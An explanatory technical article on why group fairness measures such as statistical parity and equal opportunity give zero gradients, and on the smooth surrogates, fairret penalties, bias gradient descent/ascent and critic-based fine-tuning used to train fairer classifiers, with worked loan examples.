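# Differentiable proxies for group bias in machine-learning models

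## Group fairness measures and why gradient descent cannot use them

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and loan applicants to refuse. Lenders, courts and hospitals use classifiers trained on past data, and researchers have found that these can treat people differently by sex, race or age. Group fairness measures quantify that difference. A developer would like to train the classifier to reduce it, just as ordinary training reduces wrong predictions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot do this directly because it cannot determine from the measures which way to adjust the model. Differentiable proxies are substitute quantities that gradient descent can use, because they approximate the fairness measure and vary smoothly as the model changes.

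Most classifiers decide in two steps. The model first gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that a good outcome looks more likely. A threshold, commonly 0.5, then turns the score into a decision. A protected attribute, such as sex or race, defines the groups. Computing a group fairness measure requires the decisions, the protected attribute and, for most measures, the true outcomes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called such measures "oblivious" because they do not depend on a person's other features or on how the model works inside.

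### The measures, from one table

Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 200 past borrowers, 100 women and 100 men, whose repayment history it already knows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, classifier approves (true positives) | 28 | 40 |
| Repaid, classifier refuses (false negatives) | 12 | 10 |
| Defaulted, classifier approves (false positives) | 18 | 10 |
| Defaulted, classifier refuses (true negatives) | 42 | 40 |

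Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, define it as follows, where Ŷ is the decision and A is the group (here 0 for women and 1 for men):

SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04

The minus sign means that women are approved at a lower rate. A value of zero is called statistical parity, or demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to this measure because it does not use true outcomes. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy men and uncreditworthy women at the same rate. Second, a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would fail it whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the table, such a lender would get 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, which is further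 from zero than the flawed classifier's result.

The other measures use the true outcomes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's repayers whom the classifier approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the group's defaulters whom it approves. For women the TPR is 28/40 = 0.70 and the FPR is 18/60 = 0.30. For men they are 40/50 = 0.80 and 10/50 = 0.20. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap in true positive rates:

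EOD = TPR(women) − TPR(men) = 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10

So a woman who would repay is less likely to get a loan than a man who would repay. Equalised odds is stricter and requires the groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR. This classifier meets neither requirement, with a TPR gap of −0.10 and an FPR gap of +0.10.

Equalised odds implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse, because equal opportunity places no condition on people who default. Savani and colleagues mistakenly describe the two as identical when the outcome and the protected attribute are both binary. Their fractions for the TPR and FPR also have the wrong denominator, which counts both groups together, although the conditional probabilities beside the fractions are correct.

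SPD and EOD can disagree because a group's approval rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the share of the group that repays. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses this identity to split SPD into parts from true positives, false positives and unequal repayment rates, which can offset one another. In this example they nearly cancel. If half of the women had repaid, as half of the men did, the same error rates would have produced an SPD of exactly zero. Under the tolerance of 0.05 that Savani and colleagues set in their experiments, this classifier passes for SPD but fails for EOD.

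### An average that can hide both gaps

Equalised odds involves two gaps, and developers who compare many models usually want one number. Average odds difference (AOD) supplies one by averaging the gaps with their signs:

AOD = ½ [(FPR(women) − FPR(men)) + (TPR(women) − TPR(men))] = ½ [0.10 − 0.10] = 0

The classifier in the table therefore gets a perfect AOD while failing both conditions of equalised odds. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, explain that an AOD of zero means only that the sum of the two rates is the same in both groups. AOD detects whether a classifier leans towards approving one group, but not whether it is worse at telling repayers from defaulters in one group, as it is here, where 70% of the decisions about women are right, against 80% of those about men. Hardt and colleagues designed equalised odds partly to penalise models that work well only for the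 majority, and the signed average can miss these models.

Because of this cancellation, AOD can also reach zero without any benefit to women who would have repaid. Suppose the women's FPR had started at 0.20, equal to the men's, with the TPR gap at −0.10. AOD would have been −0.05. Approving six more women who go on to default would bring it to zero.

The measure is still widely used. According to the documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that IBM launched, an AOD of zero "indicates equality of odds", which the table contradicts. In April 2024 a user opened an AIF360 issue objecting that the toolkit wrongly presents the measure as a relaxation of equalised odds. In *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, a GitHub discussion among developers of the Fairlearn toolkit, a reviewer was also surprised that the gaps could cancel, and asked whether the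 whole point was to keep the two rates apart. The cancellation is easily avoided. AIF360's average odds error function takes absolute values before averaging, and Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps. Both measures give 0.10 for the lender's classifier, and both reach zero only when equalised odds holds.

The size of the gap matters too. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works through an example in which two groups have true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The gaps, 0.3 and −0.2, are both large, but their signed average is only 0.05 because they partly cancel.

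### Why the measures have no slope

A neural network computes its scores from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient descent trains the network by adjusting them in small steps. At each step the training program runs the network on a sample of data and computes a loss, a number that is high when the scores fit the true outcomes badly. It then works out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight w moves a little way downhill,

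w ← w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where η is a small step size, and the program repeats the process many thousands of times. The method never tries out alternative models and compares them. Everything it learns about where to go next comes from the slopes.

Suppose a woman in the table who repaid has a score of 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier refuses her. If a small change to a weight raises her score to 0.48, the classifier still refuses her, the number of approved women is still 46, and SPD is still −0.04. The measures do not change until her score crosses 0.5, when the number of approved women rises to 47, SPD jumps to −0.03, and EOD jumps from −0.10 to −0.075. Each measure is therefore a step function of any single weight. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

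The chain rule, which training software uses to compute gradients, leads to the same result. If sᵢ is person i's score and ŷᵢ the decision, then

∂SPD/∂w = Σᵢ (∂SPD/∂ŷᵢ) × (∂ŷᵢ/∂sᵢ) × (∂sᵢ/∂w)

The first factor is 1/100 for each woman and −1/100 for each man. The last factor depends on the network and is generally not zero. The middle factor is the slope of the yes-or-no decision with respect to the score. It is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the product is zero there too. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, made this argument for every measure expressible in terms of rates of positive and negative decisions, including statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. They noted that the gradients of such measures are "zero almost everywhere" and concluded that one cannot expect gradient methods to succeed on them.

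More data does not help. With 10,000 borrowers in each group, the steps would be a hundred times smaller and closer together, but the measure would still be flat between them.

Giving fairness more weight does not help either. The usual method, which *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) sets out in general form, is to minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unfairness multiplied by a weight λ. If the penalty is the absolute value of SPD itself, its gradient is zero whatever the value of λ. The network then trains exactly as it would without the penalty, and no error message appears. The gradient is also zero at a true minimum, so gradient descent cannot use this term to distinguish a badly biased classifier from a perfectly fair one.

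The ordinary loss avoids this problem because it is computed from scores. Cross-entropy, the standard choice for classifiers, is −ln(s) for a person with score s who repaid and −ln(1 − s) for one who defaulted, so any small change in the score toward the correct outcome lowers the loss. For the woman above, the loss falls from 0.755 to 0.734 as her score rises from 0.47 to 0.48, although the decision about her does not change.

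Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, changes in steps, just as SPD does. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that classification error and fairness violations are both sums of yes-or-no events, so minimising either directly is a discontinuous problem. Cross-entropy is therefore already a stand-in for accuracy, and fair training needs a second stand-in for the fairness measure. This difficulty is specific to classification. In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) note that common fairness measures are already differentiable in regression, where the model outputs a quantity such as a price and there is no threshold. Within classification, the problem extends beyond neural networks. Cruz and colleagues encountered the same flat steps when training ensembles of decision trees, using a method that also relies on gradients.

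### Ways out, and two meanings of "proxy"

One method replaces the yes-or-no decision in the measure with a smooth function of the score; Song and colleagues call this the dominant approach. Another trains a second network, either a critic that predicts how biased the model is or an adversary that predicts the protected attribute, and sends gradients back through it. The third method searches without gradients, for instance by changing the weights at random and keeping the version that does best on the actual measure.

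Smooth formulas, critics and adversaries all yield a proxy, a differentiable quantity that training minimises in place of the actual measure. Savani and colleagues call their critic a "differentiable proxy for bias", and Cruz and colleagues write of proxies for fairness metrics. Other writers use the term "surrogate".

Elsewhere in writing on fairness, "proxy" means a feature that reveals group membership, as a postcode may reveal race. Hardt and colleagues call such features "redundant encodings" and say they are why deleting the protected attribute from the data does not make a classifier fair. If a lender's training loss falls while its SPD stays the same, the problem is in its optimisation rather than its data, so dropping the postcode will not fix it.

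### Four stages at which to intervene

Researchers traditionally sort debiasing methods by when they act. Pre-processing alters the data before training. Yu and colleagues, for example, weight the records so that good and bad outcomes are equally common within every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says the main advantage is that the altered data can be used with almost any kind of model, though Cruz and colleagues caution that clean data may not guarantee a fair classifier. In-processing changes the training itself, most often by adding a fairness term to the loss. The same survey says this typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because one optimisation handles both. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. It needs no retraining, but the lender must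 know each applicant's protected attribute at the time of decision.

In 2020, Savani and colleagues added a fourth stage, intra-processing. They reasoned that developers now commonly adapt large trained models to narrower tasks, and that retraining such a model from scratch for fairness is expensive. An intra-processing method takes the trained model and a dataset, usually held-out validation data, and returns new weights. *SWiFT* (2025) fits this description because it fine-tunes a biased image classifier for a few rounds on validation data.

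The meaning of "intra-processing" has since changed. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) defines it as mitigation while the model is in use, "without requiring additional training". *FairLangProc* (2025) attributes a similar definition to Savani and colleagues, but their own critic-based method would not qualify because it consists of further training.

The missing slope matters most for in-processing and intra-processing, which have to set the weights of a whole network. Savani and colleagues considered running a leading gradient-free optimiser on all the weights at once, but judged that this would take too much computation, so they ran it on one layer at a time. Reweighting the data keeps the ordinary loss, which gradient descent can minimise as usual. Post-processing has very few numbers to set. Hardt and colleagues showed that the best way to adjust a yes-or-no classifier to meet equalised odds is the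 solution of a linear program with four variables: the chance of final approval for people the classifier approved and for people it refused, in each of two groups. A computer can solve this exactly, using the fairness measure itself as the constraint.

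## Smooth formulas that replace the yes-or-no decision

SPD, EOD and the other measures are flat because they contain the yes-or-no decision. A smooth formula keeps the rest of the measure and replaces the decision with a function g that rises gradually with the score. For the lender, this gives

SPD proxy = (average of g(sᵢ) over women) − (average of g(sᵢ) over men)

For EOD, the averages run only over people who repaid. The factor in the chain rule that used to be zero is now the slope of g:

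∂(SPD proxy)/∂w = Σᵢ (±1/nᵢ) × g′(sᵢ) × (∂sᵢ/∂w)

Here nᵢ is the size of person i's group, and the sign is plus for women and minus for men. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* that the published formulas differ in what they put in place of the decision. A steep g closely resembles the decision but is almost flat away from the threshold. A gentle g has a slope everywhere, but its averages can be far from the real approval rates.

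### Covariance with the distance from the boundary

One early formula, from Zafar, Valera and colleagues' *Fairness Constraints* (2017), was meant to produce classifiers that satisfy the "80% rule". This rule, supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's. The paper used logistic regression and support vector machines, which draw a boundary through the space of features and approve everyone on one side. Training these classifiers is a convex problem, so any minimum the search finds is the best one. Adding the 80% rule makes the problem non-convex, and the rule is also flat, like SPD.

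Their substitute is the covariance between group membership and the signed distance from the boundary:

Cov(z, d) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and dᵢ is positive for approved people and negative for refused ones. In logistic regression, dᵢ is a weighted sum of the person's features and equals the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)). The covariance between zᵢ and dᵢ is zero when the two groups have the same average dᵢ.

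Zafar and colleagues minimise the ordinary loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c. A smaller c should bring the selection rates closer together but may reduce accuracy. They also minimise the absolute covariance while allowing the loss to rise by at most a set percentage. Both versions remain convex. The protected attribute is used only in training, so the lender does not need to know an applicant's group to make a decision.

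### Average scores

*Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) uses the simplest substitution, g(s) = s, for neural networks. Its SPD proxy is the average score of one group minus that of the other, and its EOD proxy is the same difference among people whose true outcome is positive.

They prove that this is also a covariance, apart from a constant factor. If K of the N people have z = 1, then

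(average score where z = 1) − (average score where z = 0) = N²/(K(N − K)) × Cov(z, s)

The factor that converts the covariance into the difference in average score depends only on the group sizes, so on a fixed dataset a model that brings one to zero also brings the other to zero. The factor matters when a developer sets a tolerance. With two equal groups it is 4, so a covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of 0.04 in average score. If one group makes up a tenth of the data, the factor is about 11, and the same covariance corresponds to a difference of 0.11.

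The two covariances are not interchangeable because scores stop at 1 and log-odds have no limit. Scores of 0.95 and 0.999 differ by only 0.049, but their log-odds are 2.9 and 6.9. A few very confident predictions can therefore dominate Zafar and colleagues' formula.

A group's average score exactly equals its expected approval rate if the lender decides by lottery, giving a person with a score of 0.55 a 55% chance of approval. Buyl and colleagues interpret scores this way in their fairret framework, but warn that in practice people may still apply a hard threshold to the scores.

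### An example with ten people per group

For example, a classifier might score two groups of ten people and approve anyone who scores above a threshold of 0.5. Everyone in group A scores 0.55. In group B, eight people score 0.45 and two score 0.95. Both groups have an average score of 0.55, so the average-score formula gives an SPD of 0. But the classifier approves everyone in group A and only two people in group B, so the actual SPD is 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80. The proxy gap, which is the actual measure minus the proxy on the same model and data, is 0.80.

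If the training loss includes the square of this formula as a penalty, the penalty is already at its minimum and its slope is zero, so training would do nothing to reduce the 80-point difference in approval rates.

Log-odds do worse because the difference between the groups has the wrong sign. Each member of group A has log-odds of 0.20, while group B averages 0.43 because two very confident approvals outweigh eight narrow refusals. The difference is −0.23, and penalising it would favour raising group A's scores further or lowering group B's.

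A proxy can also show a disparity when the decisions have none. If everyone in group A scores 0.9 and everyone in group B scores 0.6, the classifier approves all twenty people and the actual SPD is 0, but the average scores differ by 0.30 and the average log-odds by 1.79. Penalizing either difference would push the model away from its best predictions without reducing any disparity in its decisions.

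This case also contradicts a remark by Zafar and colleagues that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough training set. Here the covariance with the log-odds is 0.45, and it would still be 0.45 if the dataset contained a thousand copies of each person. The covariance depends on how far people are from the boundary, and equal selection rates only fix how many are on each side.

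### Steeper curves: tanh and the sigmoid with a temperature

To get closer to the real decision, Padh and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They replace the decision with

tanh(c × max(0, d))

where d is the classifier's output before it becomes a score (the log-odds, in the examples here). The expression is 0 for everyone the classifier refuses and climbs towards 1 for people it approves, faster when the constant c is large. Padh and colleagues prove that it converges to the yes-or-no decision as c grows without limit. They also plotted it for a whole family of linear classifiers on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where it followed the true SPD more closely than the linear form did. It also did better there than an older formula, min(0, d), which registers only how far refused people fall short.

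They nevertheless recommend small values of c because large ones degrade the gradient. The convergence proof guarantees little at small values. In the example with equal averages, c = 1 gives a difference of −0.001, no better than comparing average scores, while c = 10 gives 0.76. The max also gives the formula zero slope for everyone refused, including the eight members of group B whom the classifier narrowly refuses and whose decisions would have to change for group B's approval rate to rise.

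A sigmoid centred on the threshold has a slope on both sides:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 0.5)/τ))

The temperature τ sets the width of the transition. With τ = 0.01, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.993, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.007, and a score of 0.95 becomes 1.000. Group A then averages 0.993 and group B 0.205, a difference of 0.79 against the actual 0.80. When the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, both groups average almost 1, so the difference is close to 0. The following table compares the formulas on both examples.

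| What replaces the decision | A: all 0.55; B: eight 0.45, two 0.95 | A: all 0.9; B: all 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual SPD) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Log-odds, d | −0.23 | 1.79 |
| min(0, d) | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Score, s | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| tanh, c = 1 | −0.001 | 0.59 |
| tanh, c = 10 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The slope of g is g(1 − g)/τ. As τ approaches zero, this slope vanishes for anyone not exactly at the threshold, so the smallest possible τ is not the best choice. The next table shows this effect for people who score 0.45 or 0.55.

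| Temperature τ | SPD proxy (actual: 0.80) | Slope of g at 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.66 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0000000000000000002 |

Halving the temperature from 0.01 to 0.005 reduces the proxy gap from 0.012 to 0.0001 but makes the slope about 70 times smaller. At a temperature of 0.001, the formula is in effect the actual measure again, and gradient descent cannot optimize it.

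### An error bound, and a proof that raw scores can fail

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER, a training method for fairness across many small subgroups that uses the sigmoid with a temperature. Its Theorem 2 limits how wrong the smoothed formula can be. Suppose that within a distance δ of the threshold, the density of scores in each group is at most L. Then

|proxy gap| ≤ 4Lτ ln 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ)

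The first term covers people near the threshold, who get a partial approval from g, and the second covers everyone else. In the example with equal averages, nobody scores within 0.05 of the threshold, so L is 0 and δ can be arbitrarily close to 0.05. At τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.013, just above the true error of 0.012.

SAFER's experiments used τ = 0.05, and at that temperature the guarantee is loose. For the same twenty people, the bound rises to 0.74 and the true error to 0.48. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that L is 1, the bound is 0.14, almost three times the tolerance of 0.05 that Savani and colleagues used. The bound is a worst case, and the true error can be smaller because the errors in the two groups can cancel.

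Proposition 3 in the same paper shows that raw scores have no such guarantee. The difference in average scores can miss the actual SPD by an amount arbitrarily close to 1, even when the scores have smooth distributions. In the proof, one group scores just above the threshold and the other just below it. If the groups score about 0.51 and 0.49, their averages differ by 0.02 and their approval rates by 1.00. No constant multiplier can correct both this case and the one with groups at 0.9 and 0.6. Multiplying by 50 would correct the first but turn the 0.30 difference in the second into 15, when the right answer is 0.

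An existence proof cannot show how often real data behave this way, so the paper also reports an ablation, which replaces the smoothed scores with raw ones and keeps everything else the same. It measures disparity in true positive rates from thresholded decisions on test data, counting only the part too large to attribute to chance. On census income data with more than 200 subgroups, the smoothed version reduced this disparity to about 0.001 at a cross-entropy of about 0.43. The raw version reached the same level only at about 0.57, so its predictions were considerably worse. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, using raw scores raised cross-entropy by only 0.01 to 0.02. On a small German credit dataset, the raw version never moved away from the ordinary model, however much weight the fairness term had, which the paper attributes to too small a gradient.

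The two formulas also differ in which people's scores influence training. SAFER's Theorem 7 shows that the slope with respect to a person's score shrinks at least as fast as e^(−|s − 0.5|/τ)/τ, so the gradient concentrates on people whose decisions could flip. With τ = 0.01, the two people in group B who score 0.95 have practically no influence. Under the average-score formula, they have as much influence as the eight who score 0.45, although raising the 0.95 scores would not change any decision. This concentration is a disadvantage when a network is very confident. Nearly all scores are then close to 0 or 1, and a low temperature leaves almost no slope, so a developer has to consider the spread of the scores when choosing the temperature.

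### fairret: one framework for many measures

Buyl and colleagues built fairret as a package for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. It starts from average scores and extends them to any measure that compares the following ratio across groups:

γ(group) = average of (α₀ + s × β₀) / average of (α₁ + s × β₁)

Both averages run over the group. The α and β terms may depend on a person's features and true outcome y, but not on the group or the model. For the approval rate, the numerator averages s and the denominator is 1. For the true positive rate, the numerator averages s × y and the denominator averages y. For precision, the share of approved people who repay, the numerator averages s × y and the denominator averages s. The same form also covers treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. In these last two measures the score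 also appears in the denominator, which makes them harder to optimise.

A developer can turn γ into a penalty in two ways. Violation penalties compute |γ(group)/γ(overall) − 1| for each group and combine the results, for instance with a smooth approximation of the maximum that the package calls SmoothMax. Dividing by the overall value prevents a model from lowering the penalty by scaling down everyone's scores. Projection penalties measure how far the scores are from the nearest set of scores that is fair and has the same overall γ. The program first searches for that set, then holds it fixed while computing the gradient. Ten optimisation steps were enough for the search in the experiments. For statistical parity, a violation penalty pushes every score in a group equally hard. A projection penalty pushes hardest on the high scores in a group whose rate is above the overall rate, and on the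 low scores in a group whose rate is below it.

Buyl and colleagues prove that each penalty is zero exactly when the fairness condition holds. However, when the formula uses scores, the condition applies to decisions made by lottery, with each person's score as their chance of approval. In the example with equal averages, the violation is 0 for both groups. If it were computed from the decisions, it would be 0.67 for both, because the approval rates are 1.00 and 0.20 and the overall rate is 0.60. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a steeper sigmoid, which causes the same loss of gradient.

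They tested the penalties on four datasets. For statistical parity and equal opportunity, both kinds reduced the violation while the models ranked people almost as well as before, and projection worked better. For precision and treatment equality, no method worked well. A projection penalty usually made both fairness and ranking worse, while SmoothMax was more consistent and never increased the violation. But they computed these violations from the scores too, so the results show that training lowers the formula's value but don't show how it affects the thresholded decisions.

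*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* fills part of that gap by measuring how two fairret penalties affect thresholded decisions on five datasets. With a suitable weight, each penalty cut the disparity in true positive rates by at least half on every dataset, again counting only the part of the disparity too large to be explained by chance. Formulas based on average scores can therefore work in practice, despite the counterexamples. However, the penalties reduced prediction quality more than SAFER did, with cross-entropies of 0.43 and 0.46 on the census data, against 0.38 for SAFER. Smoothing may explain only some of that difference, since SAFER also gives less weight to disparities that could be noise.

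### Bias gradient descent/ascent

A developer can also use a smooth formula without trusting its value. Marcinkevičs and colleagues do this in bias gradient descent/ascent, an intra-processing method that works as follows:

1. Compute the actual measure, SPD or EOD, from the trained network's thresholded decisions on a held-out validation set, and record whether it is positive or negative.
2. Draw a minibatch, a small random sample of the validation data, and compute the average-score formula on it.
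3. Change each weight by w ← w − sign × η × (slope of the formula with respect to w). If the initial bias was positive, this lowers the formula (descent). If it was negative, this raises it (ascent).
4. Choose the threshold again, so that it maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, on the validation set.
5. Compute the actual measure and the balanced accuracy with the new threshold, and save the weights.
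6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. At the end, discard every saved network whose balanced accuracy is below a chosen floor, and return the one whose actual measure is closest to zero.

The formula supplies only the direction of each step, and the actual measure determines when to stop. This matters in the example with equal averages, where a squared penalty has no slope but the signed formula does, even though its value is 0. Because the actual SPD is +0.80, each step correctly lowers group A's scores relative to group B's.

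The sign stays the same, so the updates continue after the bias reaches zero and create a bias in the other direction. Step 6 has to find a good network from before that happened. The change can be abrupt. If training lowered all of group A's scores from 0.55 to 0.49 and raised group B's eight scores of 0.45 to 0.51, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B, and SPD would jump from 0.80 to −1.00. Frequent checks reduce the risk of missing the best point, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues evaluated the network several times in each epoch (one pass through the data).

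Nothing in step 3 rewards correct predictions, so only small steps, early stopping and the floor on balanced accuracy limit the loss of accuracy. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used a step size of 0.00001 and at most 200 epochs on tabular data, and 8 or 10 epochs on chest X-rays. They found that the method was more sensitive to the floor than to any other setting. For the census data, they set the floor at 0.80 when reducing EOD and 0.62 when reducing SPD. The lower floor permits a large loss of accuracy, since random guessing scores 0.50.

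The average-score formula contains no threshold, so re-choosing the threshold in step 4 does not affect it. A sigmoid with a temperature would need re-centring each time the threshold changes. SAFER avoids this by fixing the threshold before training starts.

The method uses the same validation data to update the weights and to select the final network, so that network can look fairer on those data than it is. In one chest X-ray experiment with about 900 validation images, the selected networks had an average EOD of 0.00 on the validation set and −0.08 on new patients.

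## Training a critic to predict the bias

A bias critic, the second network that predicts how biased the classifier is, removes the need to write a smooth formula for each fairness measure and decide what should replace the yes-or-no decision. The developer trains the critic on batches of people for which the program has measured the classifier's bias directly, so switching from SPD to EOD only requires training it on measured EOD values instead.

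Savani and colleagues call their version adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial training usually involves two networks with opposite goals, such as one that generates fake images and another that is trained to detect them. In this version, the critic minimises its own prediction error, while the classifier minimises a combination of wrong predictions and the bias the critic predicts, so their goals differ but are not opposite.

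### The algorithm step by step

The method starts with a trained classifier f and held-out validation data. Below, f′ stands for every layer of f except the last, g for the critic, and X for the people in a minibatch.

1. Draw a minibatch at random from the validation data, with replacement, so that the same person can appear twice.
2. Run the classifier on the minibatch and compute the actual measure, such as SPD. This gives one number, μ.
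3. Feed the output of f′ for the same people into the critic, which returns a prediction b = g(f′(X)). Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the squared error (μ − b)², and leave the classifier as it is.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 m times.
5. Draw another minibatch and compute the critic's prediction b and the classifier's cross-entropy T. Adjust the classifier's weights to reduce max{1, λ(|b| − ε + δ) + 1} × T, and leave the critic as it is.
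6. Repeat step 5 m′ times.
7. Choose the threshold that gives the best value of the objective.

The program goes through all seven steps n times and returns the classifier with its threshold. It uses the protected attribute to measure bias in steps 2 and 7.

The objective in step 7 equals the classifier's balanced accuracy if its bias is below a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. Savani and colleagues write this condition without an absolute value, so an SPD of −0.20 would satisfy it as written. But they also state that the bias lies between 0 and 1, so they presumably mean its absolute value.

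Their pseudocode also mistakenly selects the threshold that "minimizes" the objective. Thresholds that break the bias limit score 0, so this would select one of them. The word probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Post-Hoc Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020), which used a different objective, a weighted sum of bias and inaccuracy, for which lower values are better. detoxai, a software library that reimplements the method, maximises the objective. It tries 100 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 by default, and keeps its starting value of 0.5 if none of them meets the bias limit.

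### From one minibatch to the whole dataset

The critic learns from minibatches, but the developer cares about the bias on all the data. Savani and colleagues justify training on minibatches with an argument from the bootstrap, a statistical method that treats a dataset as if it were the whole population and draws repeated samples from it. Each minibatch is such a sample, so minibatch biases scatter around the bias on the validation set. They argue that a critic that predicts minibatch biases accurately can also predict the validation-set bias "reasonably well". How widely the minibatch biases scatter depends on the size of the minibatch and of the groups within it.

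detoxai samples slightly differently. It shuffles the data and works through them in batches, so nobody appears twice until a pass is complete. This makes little difference when each minibatch is a small part of the dataset.

A more important gap is that the argument concerns the bias of one fixed classifier, whereas training requires knowing how the bias would change if the classifier changed. In steps 1 to 4 the classifier stays the same, and the measured bias varies only because each minibatch contains different people. The critic might learn, for instance, that SPD is higher when a minibatch contains more women whose features resemble those of approved applicants. In step 5 the people are fixed and their features change with the weights. What the critic has learned carries over if a change in the weights moves a refused woman's features to a region where approved women's features already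 lie, but it may not if the features move somewhere new.

The critic trains on the updated classifier only when the next round begins. By default, detoxai runs ten rounds, each with five critic iterations and five classifier iterations, on minibatches of 128. If each iteration uses one minibatch, as in the original algorithm, the critic processes 6,400 examples but learns from only 50 bias values, one per minibatch. A classifier trained on the same minibatches would have 6,400 labels to learn from.

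### How the loss combines bias and error

In step 5, the coefficient in front of the cross-entropy is 1 as long as the predicted bias is no larger than ε − δ. The classifier then trains for accuracy alone. The margin δ makes the penalty start slightly before the bias reaches the tolerance. Beyond that point the coefficient is

c = 1 + λ(|b| − ε + δ)

and the product rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights:

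∇(c × T) = c × ∇T + λ × T × sign(b) × ∇b

The first term is the ordinary task gradient, multiplied by c. It makes the classifier more accurate, and a larger c only makes its steps bigger. Only the second term, in which ∇b is the slope of the critic's prediction, pushes the classifier towards fairness. The sign ensures that training lowers a positive bias and raises a negative one. If the critic gets the sign wrong, training pushes the bias further from zero even when the slope is correct.

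For example, let ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and λ = 5, and suppose the critic predicts a bias of 0.24. The penalty starts at 0.04, so the excess is 0.20 and the coefficient is 1 + 5 × 0.20 = 2. The table compares a classifier that fits the data moderately well with one that fits them very well.

| Task loss T | Loss c × T | Multiplier on ∇T | Multiplier on ∇b | Rise in T that cancels a 0.01 cut in predicted bias |
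|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The predicted bias is the same in both rows, but the pressure to reduce it is ten times weaker in the second. The task gradient usually shrinks too. For a single person who repaid, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds falls from 0.33 to 0.04 between these two loss levels, so the balance between the two terms changes much less than their size. At this level of predicted bias, a cut of 0.01 offsets a 2.5% increase in the task loss, however large the task loss is.

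A small cut in predicted bias offsets a relative increase in T of λ/c times the size of the cut. Savani and colleagues describe λ as setting how strict the bias constraint is. This holds close to the bias limit, where c is near 1 and λ/c is therefore close to λ. At a predicted bias of 0.24, however, raising λ also raises c. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 50 raises the increase in T that a 0.01 cut offsets from 2.5% to only 4.5%, and no λ can bring it above 5%. A developer whose classifier remains very biased may find that a larger λ barely helps.

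Training can also settle at a bias above the 0.04 tolerance. Just above it, with λ = 5, reducing the bias by 0.01 offsets a 5% increase in task loss. If the reduction would raise the task loss by more than that, the bias can stay above the tolerance. Below 0.04, the penalty doesn't favor further reductions, so the method aims for an acceptable bias rather than the smallest one.

If the task loss is zero, the whole product is zero, whatever the bias. For equalised odds and equal opportunity, this is harmless on the data in question, because a classifier that makes no mistakes has no gap in error rates. For SPD, it is a limitation. The lender who approved exactly the borrowers who would repay had an SPD of −0.10, which would give a coefficient of 1.3, but the product would still be zero, the lowest possible loss. A large network could also bring the task loss close to zero by memorising the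 validation data, and its error rates for new applicants could then differ between groups without increasing the training loss.

The paper's text gives a different coefficient, λ × |b|, for a bias beyond the limit. In the example, this would be 1.2 instead of 2. At a bias of 0.05 it would be 0.25, which is less than the coefficient of 1 for a fair classifier, so the loss would fall as the bias crossed the limit. The formula in the pseudocode is clearly the intended one, because it rises continuously from 1.

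The version in *Post-Hoc Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* adds the two quantities instead of multiplying them:

(1 − λ) × b + λ × T

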